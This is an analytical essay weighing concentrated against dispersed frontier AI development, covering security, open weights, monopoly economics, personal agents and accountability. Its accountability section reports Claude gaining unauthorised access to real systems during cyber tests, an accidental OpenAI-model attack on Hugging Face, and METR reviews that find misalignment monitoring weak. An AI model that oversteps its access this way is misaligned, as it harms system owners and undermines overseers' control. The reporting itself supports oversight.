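One argument for concentration, often called the attack-surface argument, is that fewer developers give intruders fewer places to try. Thieves who want a frontier model need to break into only one of several comparable developers, and they can pick the one with the weakest protection. With fewer developers, there are fewer employees, buildings and copies of the weights to guard, and a government could assign its best security specialists to them.

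A single large project would also be a more valuable target, and every interested spy agency would concentrate on it. Suppose a hostile state has a 50% chance of stealing from it. With three separate developers, the chance of at least one theft would be just as high if the state's chance against each were about 21%. For separate projects to be as safe as one, splitting the state's effort three ways would have to cut its chance against each by more than half. That seems unlikely, so merging projects probably reduces the risk of theft. But a successful theft could do more harm, since the thief would get the former rivals' combined research and no other developer would have anything comparable.

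Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that attempts to keep powerful models in few hands would fail. Copying a model's weights costs nothing, and determined people could get them by bribing or blackmailing an employee, or by taking a job with access. Others could train their own model for about $100 million, or volunteers could connect their gaming computers to train one together.

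The part about cost is badly out of date, because Anthropic now spends almost a hundred times as much on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. But rivals can also imitate a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, which takes much less compute than building the same ability from scratch. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei said that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, a company that guards its weights perfectly still loses part of its lead whenever it sells access. To keep a capability to themselves, a few developers would have to restrict who uses their models as well as who holds them.

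### Why defenders need access

Howard also thought restriction would make people less safe. Someone with full access to a model can retrain it and study its workings, while everyone else gets a limited service. If AI became extremely powerful, the few people with full access would have an enormous advantage over the rest of society, including the governments meant to regulate them. Howard would rather trust that most people will use AI to create and to protect. If access were open, experts in cybersecurity and biological weapons could use the best tools to look for threats.

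Howard would regulate risky uses of AI instead of the models, and would require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He reasoned that if AI can find a weakness an attacker could use, it can also help defenders find it first. Securing every machine that prints DNA, to use his example, would be a big job, but a smaller and less invasive one than restricting every computer in the world. His argument is stronger for finding weaknesses than for repairing them, because an attacker needs only one unsecured machine.

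Two essays from 2025 developed this position. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that efforts to stop capable models from spreading are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They preferred resilience, meaning defences that still work when dangerous models are widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepted that access will spread but emphasised the "adaptation buffer" before it does, when governments and companies can prepare for a capability that only a few developers have so far. On this view, having few holders is useful, but only temporarily.

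The accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the claim about defenders. The models responsible were GPT-5.6 Sol and another that OpenAI described as "even more capable", according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with frontier models through commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and running it locally kept sensitive data inside the company.

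This is good evidence that some defenders need a capable model whose provider can't refuse them. It also counts against the assumption that dangerous models are safe with a leading developer, since nobody had to steal these models or publish their weights. But the defenders managed with a model behind the frontier, which weakens the case for publishing the best models. A developer could also approve trusted security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advised defenders to have a suitable model ready before they need one.

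### The dispute over open weights

A week after that disclosure, 25 companies and organisations signed the open letter defending open weights. The immediate cause was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the American frontier, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering whether to bar American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, which left Anthropic the most prominent developer that had not.

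The signers argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". With open weights, many researchers can examine a model, find its faults and develop safeguards. The signers compare this to open-source software, which many people inspect and which now supports most of the internet.

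The comparison with open-source software is only partly right, because openness probably helps more with finding a model's faults than with removing them. A programmer who finds a fault in an open-source program can usually see which lines cause it and propose a repair, and users can install the corrected version. Researchers with a model's weights can study it much more thoroughly than ordinary customers can, but the weights are billions of numbers, which are far harder to read than code. If the researchers find a dangerous ability and the developer removes it from the next version, people who want that ability can keep the old one.

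In his reply, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

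Amodei disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Biology worries him most, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. In software, a defender who finds a flaw first can remove it, and copying the repair costs almost nothing. A vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before it reaches billions of people. This seems the most important point in the exchange, and the letter doesn't discuss biology.

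Both sides have commercial reasons for their views. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, several other signers publish or host models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting safety rules that would protect its business. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had made the letter's argument on its own behalf in June, when the US government cut off its most powerful model. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't settle whether attackers have an advantage over defenders in biology.

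### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how an attacker could exploit them. Around 50 partners that build or maintain important software used it to look for flaws in their own code, in an effort called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The independent developer Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to give the software industry time to prepare.

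Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Security firms and Anthropic's own staff checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were real and serious.

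Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic explained that many reports were recent and that some repairs never appear in public notices. It also acknowledged that the volunteers who maintain much of this software were overloaded, and that some had asked it to slow down. Early access had therefore given defenders a long list of flaws, but they needed time mostly for human work that better AI had not yet replaced.

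In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few flaws had been fixed and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without the details. Anthropic can reasonably answer that describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But with restricted release in general, the secrecy that protects the public also prevents it from checking how large the danger was or whether the developer handled it well.

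Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. But those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. Schneier and Anthropic could therefore both be right, he about finding flaws and Anthropic in worrying about how attackers would use the model.

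Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would get access, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, Glasswing was reaching at most one in a thousand of the defenders who needed help. Glasswing protected a much larger share of people, because the partners' software has very many users. Still, equipping defenders in stages lets a company or government decide which of them have to wait.

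Anthropic later replaced much of this restriction with two versions of the same model. *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public can use the model as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 for security or biological research. This is closer to what defenders of concentration have in mind, where many people can use the model but the developer keeps control. It also has the weakness that Hugging Face ran into, because people who haven't been vetted may need help urgently.

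Central control creates another risk for defenders inside the programme, who can all lose their tools on the same day if they rely on one supplier. In the summer, US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable, and Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations only after the government approved. Officials may have had good reasons, but defenders outside the United States have no say in when they get their tools back.

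### How long restraint lasts

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. AISI describes the period before open-weight models catch up as "preparation time" for defenders. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber skills, down from six to ten months.

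A lag of four to seven months from April 2026 would have ended between August and November. Mythos was well ahead of the trend, so the actual lag may have been longer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed Kimi K3 jointly with AISI and found it better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in June.

Moonshot then showed that developers of open-weight models can also limit dangerous capabilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing the weights, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) linked the decision to growing fears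 about AI-powered cyberattacks.

Leaving dangerous material out of training should last longer than teaching a model to refuse, because anyone who downloads the model would have to supply the missing knowledge instead of just removing a refusal. But people with enough money and skill could supply it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with substantially more compute spent on the later stages of training. So most of the jump in hacking ability seems to have come from further training of an existing model, which other holders of published weights can also attempt. Amodei mentions research on "modular" training methods that might make open-weight models safer, though he treats this as promising, not as a solution.

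In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found these while testing unreleased models and could not fix them by themselves. They told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. *The Record* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

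This is probably the best case so far for having few developers at the frontier. Two companies could agree on what to say and when, and warn governments before criminals knew where to look. Thirty companies with the same discovery would have found that much harder, and if the models had been open from the start, there might have been no warning. But most of the world's cryptographers can't examine the result, and organisations have to decide how urgently to replace their systems without knowing what is wrong with them. People in countries that weren't briefed also have to trust that the briefed governments will use the knowledge only for defence.

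The warning period may be short, since two companies found such weaknesses independently and a third could too. Raschka measured open models as about three months behind public models, but the companies used unreleased models, so an open model with the same ability is probably further away than that. But even after bringing the date forward, neither company plans to finish its own move to the newer standards before the first half of 2027. Hospitals, banks and small firms with old equipment will presumably need longer than two of the world's best-funded technology companies.

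Restraint by a few developers therefore protects people only if the repair takes less time than the lag before others catch up. Many software flaws can be fixed in that time. Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, although the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed and the slow installation of updates add to this. In cryptography, the repair may take about as long as the lag. In biology, the repair could take years while the lag is only months, so restraint by the leading developers would only postpone the danger unless those behind them showed restraint too. Amodei says his proposed safety tests would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks it might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it has as much to fear from them as anyone.

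## Economies of scale and the costs of monopoly

A few developers might supply AI more cheaply than many, because each developer must pay the large fixed cost of training, while serving one more user costs little. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm could supply the whole market at a lower total cost than two or more. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra argue that the rising cost of frontier models is increasingly pushing the industry toward natural monopoly, because a market of a given size can support fewer developers as costs rise. But the market is also growing, and they think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

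### Duplicated research

Rivalry adds to the duplication by encouraging secrecy. Korinek and Vipra write that most labs shared their findings about model design quite freely before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Competition ended that practice, so a developer may now spend months on experiments that a rival has already run. A merged project would avoid this waste. It could also pool its members' computing power and perhaps train a larger model than any of them could alone.

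Some of the duplication is useful, because two teams working on the same problem may find different answers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost about $340 million to train, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which cost $5.4 million. American and Chinese developers paid about the same per calculation, and the difference came mostly from DeepSeek's design, which uses only a small part of the network for each piece of text. Such figures usually leave out the experiments before the final training run, so they understate what a new developer has to spend. Still, a single project that had settled on the expensive design might have taken much longer to find the cheap one.

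Pooled computing power might also speed up progress less than its size suggests. Research depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, which experiments to fund and how to fix a failing training run. When several companies compete, the best-run one can pull ahead, but a merged project has to rely on the management it has. And people who think AI is already developing too fast would see faster progress as a drawback.

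### When a second developer is worth having

To compare the savings with the harm from higher prices, suppose that demand for AI is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the amount people use. Each unit costs 20 to serve, and each developer pays a fixed cost F for training.

A monopolist maximizes its profit by selling 40 units at a price of 60, which earns it 40 × 40 − F = 1,600 − F. Most of its users would have paid more than 60. Their surplus, the difference between what they would have paid and what they pay, is ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. Total surplus is therefore 2,400 − F.

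Now suppose two developers each choose how much to sell, taking the other's sales as given (Cournot competition). Each sells 80/3 units, or about 26.7, and the price falls to 46.7. Each earns (80/3)² − F, or about 711 − F, and users' surplus rises to ½ × (160/3)², or about 1,422. Total surplus is about 2,844 − 2F.

The second developer adds about 444 to the total and costs F, so it is worth having only if F is below 444. But it can make a profit as long as F is below 711, because it takes some of its customers from the first developer. Those customers are a gain for the second developer but not for society. If F is between the two figures, the market will sustain a second developer that costs more than it adds. The table extends the example to four developers.

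| Developers | Price | Users' surplus | Total surplus before fixed costs | Last one adds to the total if F is below | Last one makes a profit if F is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 800 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 2,844 | 444 | 711 |
| 3 | 40 | 1,800 | 3,000 | 156 | 400 |
| 4 | 36 | 2,048 | 3,072 | 72 | 256 |

Users gain from every extra developer, so whether monopoly is better depends on how much profits count relative to users' gains. At F = 500, monopoly yields the higher total, 1,900 compared with 1,844 for two developers. But users get only 800 under monopoly, compared with 1,422 with two developers. Two developers are better if a dollar of profit counts for less than about 92 cents of users' gains. The example also leaves out workers. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa 2026) quotes the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who warn that market power in AI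 does a "double harm" by lowering displaced workers' wages and raising AI prices.

Nobody outside the companies can say where real developers fall in this table. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending, for instance, doesn't separate training from serving users. The thresholds grow with the market, so with ten times as many users, a second developer would be worth having as long as F is below about 4,444.

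The example also assumes that all developers sell the same product. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, showed that markets tend to attract too many firms when products are identical, but can attract too few when buyers value variety. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft and found that no single model dominated across all uses. A second developer is therefore probably worth more than the example suggests.

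The efficiency case is much stronger for a monopoly whose prices a regulator controls. At F = 500, a regulator could cap the price at about 26.8. The single developer would just cover its costs, and users would gain about 2,677, far more than they get from any number of developers in the table. (Letting many companies sell the model wouldn't achieve this by itself, since the developer could collect its monopoly profit through the licence fee.)

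Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing from the rules for public utilities, such as the duty to charge similar customers similar prices. But AI models, unlike electricity, change every few months. A regulator would have to judge which experiments a developer needed to pay for, and a price cap that left no profit would give the developer little reason to improve the product.

### Innovation with and without rivals

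The example assumes the technology doesn't change, which is a serious omission for AI. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms with market power drive progress, because they can pay for research and expect to keep the rewards. In his view, their monopolies last only until somebody invents something better. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a secure monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a competitive firm does, because the new profits partly replace profits the monopolist was already earning.

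Suppose an invention cuts the cost of serving a unit from 20 to 10. The monopolist's profit before fixed costs rises from 1,600 to 45², or 2,025, a gain of 425. Suppose instead that many firms sell at a price of 20, which just covers the cost of serving, and one of them gets the invention. That firm can charge just under 20, take the whole market of 80 units and earn almost 10 on each. It gains about 800, so it has almost twice as much reason as the monopolist to invest in the invention.

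The comparison changes if the monopolist fears that a newcomer will get the invention first. If that happened, the newcomer would earn about 1,111 and the monopolist would be left with 544. The monopolist would therefore pay up to 2,025 − 544 = 1,481 for the invention, more than the newcomer would. Gilbert and Newbery made this argument in 1982 and pointed out that a monopolist might buy an invention only to keep it from others. So the threat of entry can make even a monopolist invest heavily, but the inventions it pays for may not always reach the public.

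Evidence from other industries is mixed. Aghion and colleagues (2005) found that British firms patented more as competition increased, up to a point, and then patented less. They argue that closely matched firms innovate to escape competition, while firms that have fallen behind give up if catching up would earn them too little. Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated that Intel would have improved its processors 4.2% faster without its rival AMD, but that higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year. Igami and Uetake (2020) studied hard disk makers, whose number fell from about a dozen to three. They found that innovation rose with the number of competitors until there were a few, then levelled off. Their simulations roughly supported the usual practice of blocking mergers when only three firms are left.

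Intel had to compete with its own past sales, because people who already owned an Intel chip would buy another only if it was better. An AI monopolist would mostly lack this reason to innovate, because customers lose access to a closed model when they stop paying. Publishing the weights would restore some of the pressure, since users could keep the old model for as long as they liked.

The studies give some support for having three or four strong developers, but little for having only one. OpenAI's record after releasing GPT-4 is consistent with this. It updated the model seven times between March 2023 and November 2024, repeatedly doing so soon after a rival had taken first place in a popular ranking. Over that period, the cost of producing a given amount of text fell by 92%. The same eagerness to regain the lead also contributes to the racing that makes people worry about safety.

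AI differs from disks and processors because it can help build its successor. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best internal models improves them fastest and pulls further ahead. Schumpeter's defence of monopoly depends on somebody eventually overtaking the leader, which this loop could prevent. The loop didn't protect OpenAI's early lead, since 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. But AI does more of the research now than it did then, so that record is weaker evidence that future leaders will be overtaken.

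### What has happened to prices

High prices are one sign of market power, as with the monopolist in the example, who charges three times what it costs to serve a user. But the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

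The price of a given level of AI performance fell by 66% a quarter when that level was new and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

Other methods give very different numbers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared 21,024 posted prices and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half, but leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed that figure by 0.49 log points. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models produce much more text while they reason, which customers pay for. Customers therefore pay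 far less than before for last year's abilities, but may save nothing if they want the best model for a difficult job.

Competition probably explains part of the fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that prices began to drop faster in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market with a very cheap model and OpenAI released a much cheaper one of its own. In early 2025, DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for $0.55 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that developers charge for), compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. The study concludes that o1's price reflected market power instead of cost. This goes too far, because DeepSeek may have had a cheaper design. Sixty price records are also few for dating a change in the market, but the timing does suggest that new competitors mattered.

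Open-weight models now cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, according to Demirer and colleagues. They can also lower prices for some people who keep using closed models. In the economic model behind the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, users who value AI least switch to the cheap open model, and those who value it most stay with the closed one. The closed developer then cuts its prices for the users in between, who might otherwise leave. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, so a given level of ability doesn't give a company an advantage for long.

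All of this evidence comes from a market with several rivals, so we can't use it to predict what a monopolist would charge. In preliminary work, Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut increases use by only slightly more than 10% in the short run. When customers respond that weakly, a monopolist can raise prices a lot before its profits fall. Today's prices may also be too low to last. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platforms lost money for years while they competed for users, until one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

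### Control of personal agents

Digital platforms often become monopolies because users want to be where other users are. Korinek and Vipra thought this mattered much less for AI models, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. It could matter more for personal agents, which book, buy and send messages on a person's behalf. Shops will adapt their websites to the most popular agents, and people will choose agents that work with the most shops. An agent is also inconvenient to replace once it has data on its owner's habits and access to their email and bank account.

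The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. Its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) describes some agents as becoming platforms through which people can use other companies' services without leaving the agent.

*The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) explains how a dominant company could exploit this position. The company could charge shops high commissions, recommend whichever partners paid it, or use what it knows about each customer to set the highest price that person would accept. Users might not notice any of this, because shops can add the commission to their prices and people rarely find out about a better offer their agent didn't mention. Competition between agents would protect users only if they could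 tell whether an agent was acting in their interest.

A monopoly over agents is still a forecast. Six large companies have released personal agents since mid-2026, and *Agentic Information Future*, from KGI, a research initiative at Georgetown University, raises the possibility that agents will displace the search engines and social networks that now control much of what people see. However, some of the companies releasing agents also own those search engines and social networks. Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that the companies' own assistants can draw on.

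Having many model developers wouldn't remove this danger, because a company that controls the phone or the browser could still favour its own agent. Conversely, a few developers could supply a wide choice of agents if the rules kept access open. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* lists duties in the European Union's Digital Markets Act that could help. Companies that control major operating systems must let users remove a pre-installed agent, unless it is essential, and must give rival agents the same access to a device's features as their own agents have.

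Businesses that build on someone else's model have a similar problem, because the developer may also compete with them. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes requiring developers that sell access to their models to treat all those customers neutrally, much as net neutrality rules would require of broadband companies. According to Bologa, the US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia, which has a $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, could use the platform to tie developers to its chips. Nvidia says that Hugging Face will continue to support other companies' hardware.

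### Spending profits on influence

A monopolist can also spend its profits on protecting its position. Posner (1975), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, argued that firms will spend money to win or keep a monopoly as long as the expected profits exceed the expense, and that this spending should count as a cost of monopoly to society.

In the example with F = 500, a monopolist earns 1,100 but would earn only 211 if a second developer entered. It would therefore be willing to spend up to 889 on lobbying, donations and lawsuits to keep that rival out. The efficiency gain from having one developer instead of two was only 56, so it would disappear if the monopolist spent more than that on influence and the spending produced nothing else of value.

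A company that also ran most people's agents would have influence that money can't easily buy because, as Colville points out, it would help decide which political news those people see. Two or three large developers could still lobby together for rules that kept others out. But they also have reasons to contradict each other, as Nvidia and Anthropic did over open weights. When they do, officials hear more than one expert account of what the technology can do.

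## Whether a few developers are easier to hold to account

A company can be careful and well liked without being accountable to anyone. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, but it needs information to do so. The actor may then face consequences.

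Accountability needs all of these steps. If a developer publishes long safety reports that nobody can check, outsiders have to take its word. If an inspector finds a fault but can't make the developer fix it, the inspector can only complain. Having few developers could make one step easier and another harder.

### Getting an explanation

One argument for having few developers is that qualified inspectors are scarce. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the employee-like access it had promised in September. They have company equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). At six inspectors per developer, five developers would need 30 inspectors and fifty would need 300. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators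 need expertise in frontier models but shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The equity restriction excludes many of the people who know the company best. Inspectors who stay with one company can also learn how it trains its models and remember its past promises.

A large developer has the resources to explain itself at length. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. It divides its argument about misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) into eight claims, which reviewers can test one at a time, and it includes a section on how the company might be wrong.

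Preparing to show its records to outsiders also helped Anthropic find an incident it had overlooked. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. According to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August risk report also disclosed that filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors.

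Much of this openness is voluntary, and a developer can change its promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Calvin also objects that Anthropic told Congress its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, a statement it later walked back. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled this better.

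Legislators can ask someone other than the company about an AI incident. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR had investigated OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face. But outside evaluators can report only what they have been able to see.

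### What outside reviewers could see

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR later issued an updated review that took account of expected changes to Anthropic's public report, and published both reviews so that readers could compare them. This is close to Bovens's idea of accountability, since METR, as the forum, questioned an explanation and Anthropic, as the actor, had to improve it.

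In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, a reason that weakens each time the models improve, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

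For that review, METR saw only the internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) emphasised that Anthropic gave up the veto over its embedded METR evaluators under the arrangement it announced in October. Anthropic kept a right to require narrow redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, used extensive private data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

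In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version described research as significantly faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded much more certain than Anthropic's own staff were.

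Anthropic's reason for the redactions partly supports having fewer developers. A company without rivals would have no competitors to hide commercial secrets from, so it could let inspectors publish more. But it would still have to keep secrets from thieves and foreign governments, and it would have less need to impress customers or recruits by being open. A regulator with the power to demand evidence could also solve much of the problem without reducing the number of developers, by reading everything and protecting what is confidential.

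OpenAI made similar arrangements in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A short delay may let a company fix a fault before attackers learn of it, but if the delay is long, the public might not read about a model's dangers until its successor is already in use.

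Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

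The objection about authority is the most serious. A bank supervisor can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't end the arrangement. METR's published criticism shows that it doesn't simply do what Anthropic wants, but it relies on Anthropic for access and on embarrassment to get the company to change. The objection about personal ties might become stronger with fewer developers. If an evaluator's only possible future employers are the two companies being evaluated, criticising either could hurt the evaluator's job prospects.

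Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The November assessment fell well short of this standard, and METR acknowledged this by describing what it couldn't show.

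### Rivals as a yardstick

A regulator that oversees only one company may understand it thoroughly and still not know how well it should perform. If the company says that a dangerous fault was unavoidable, the regulator has no other company to compare it with. Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) addresses a similar problem, in which a regulator doesn't know how cheaply a local monopoly could operate. The regulator can cap each firm's price at the average cost of similar firms elsewhere. A firm then keeps what it saves by cutting costs and can't raise its own price by wasting money.

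The same idea can be applied to safety. Suppose each developer's record of accidents y has two parts, θ, the danger that nobody could have avoided with current technology, and x, the developer's own carelessness:

y = θ + x

With a single developer, the regulator sees only the total. With n developers, it can subtract the average record of the other n − 1, which removes θ. What remains is the developer's carelessness compared with the others'. If carelessness varies independently between developers with a standard deviation of σ, the others' average misses the typical level by about:

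σ/√(n − 1)

With two developers the typical error is σ, and with five it is σ/2. Halving it again would take 17 developers. A third developer reduces the error by 29%, but a tenth reduces it by only 6%. So a regulator loses a great deal when a few developers become one, but fairly little when many become a few.

The calculation assumes that developers make mistakes independently. If all of them skip the same test because they are racing, each will look normal next to the others. Shleifer also recognised that firms could defeat the method by colluding, which is easier when there are few of them. A regulator would therefore need some standards that don't depend on what the industry usually does.

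Evaluators have begun to make such comparisons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that redactions withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so. Developers also learn from each other's records. Cotra often talks to researchers who read other companies' safety reports to see how they solve practical problems, though the reports usually lack the detail needed to copy a method.

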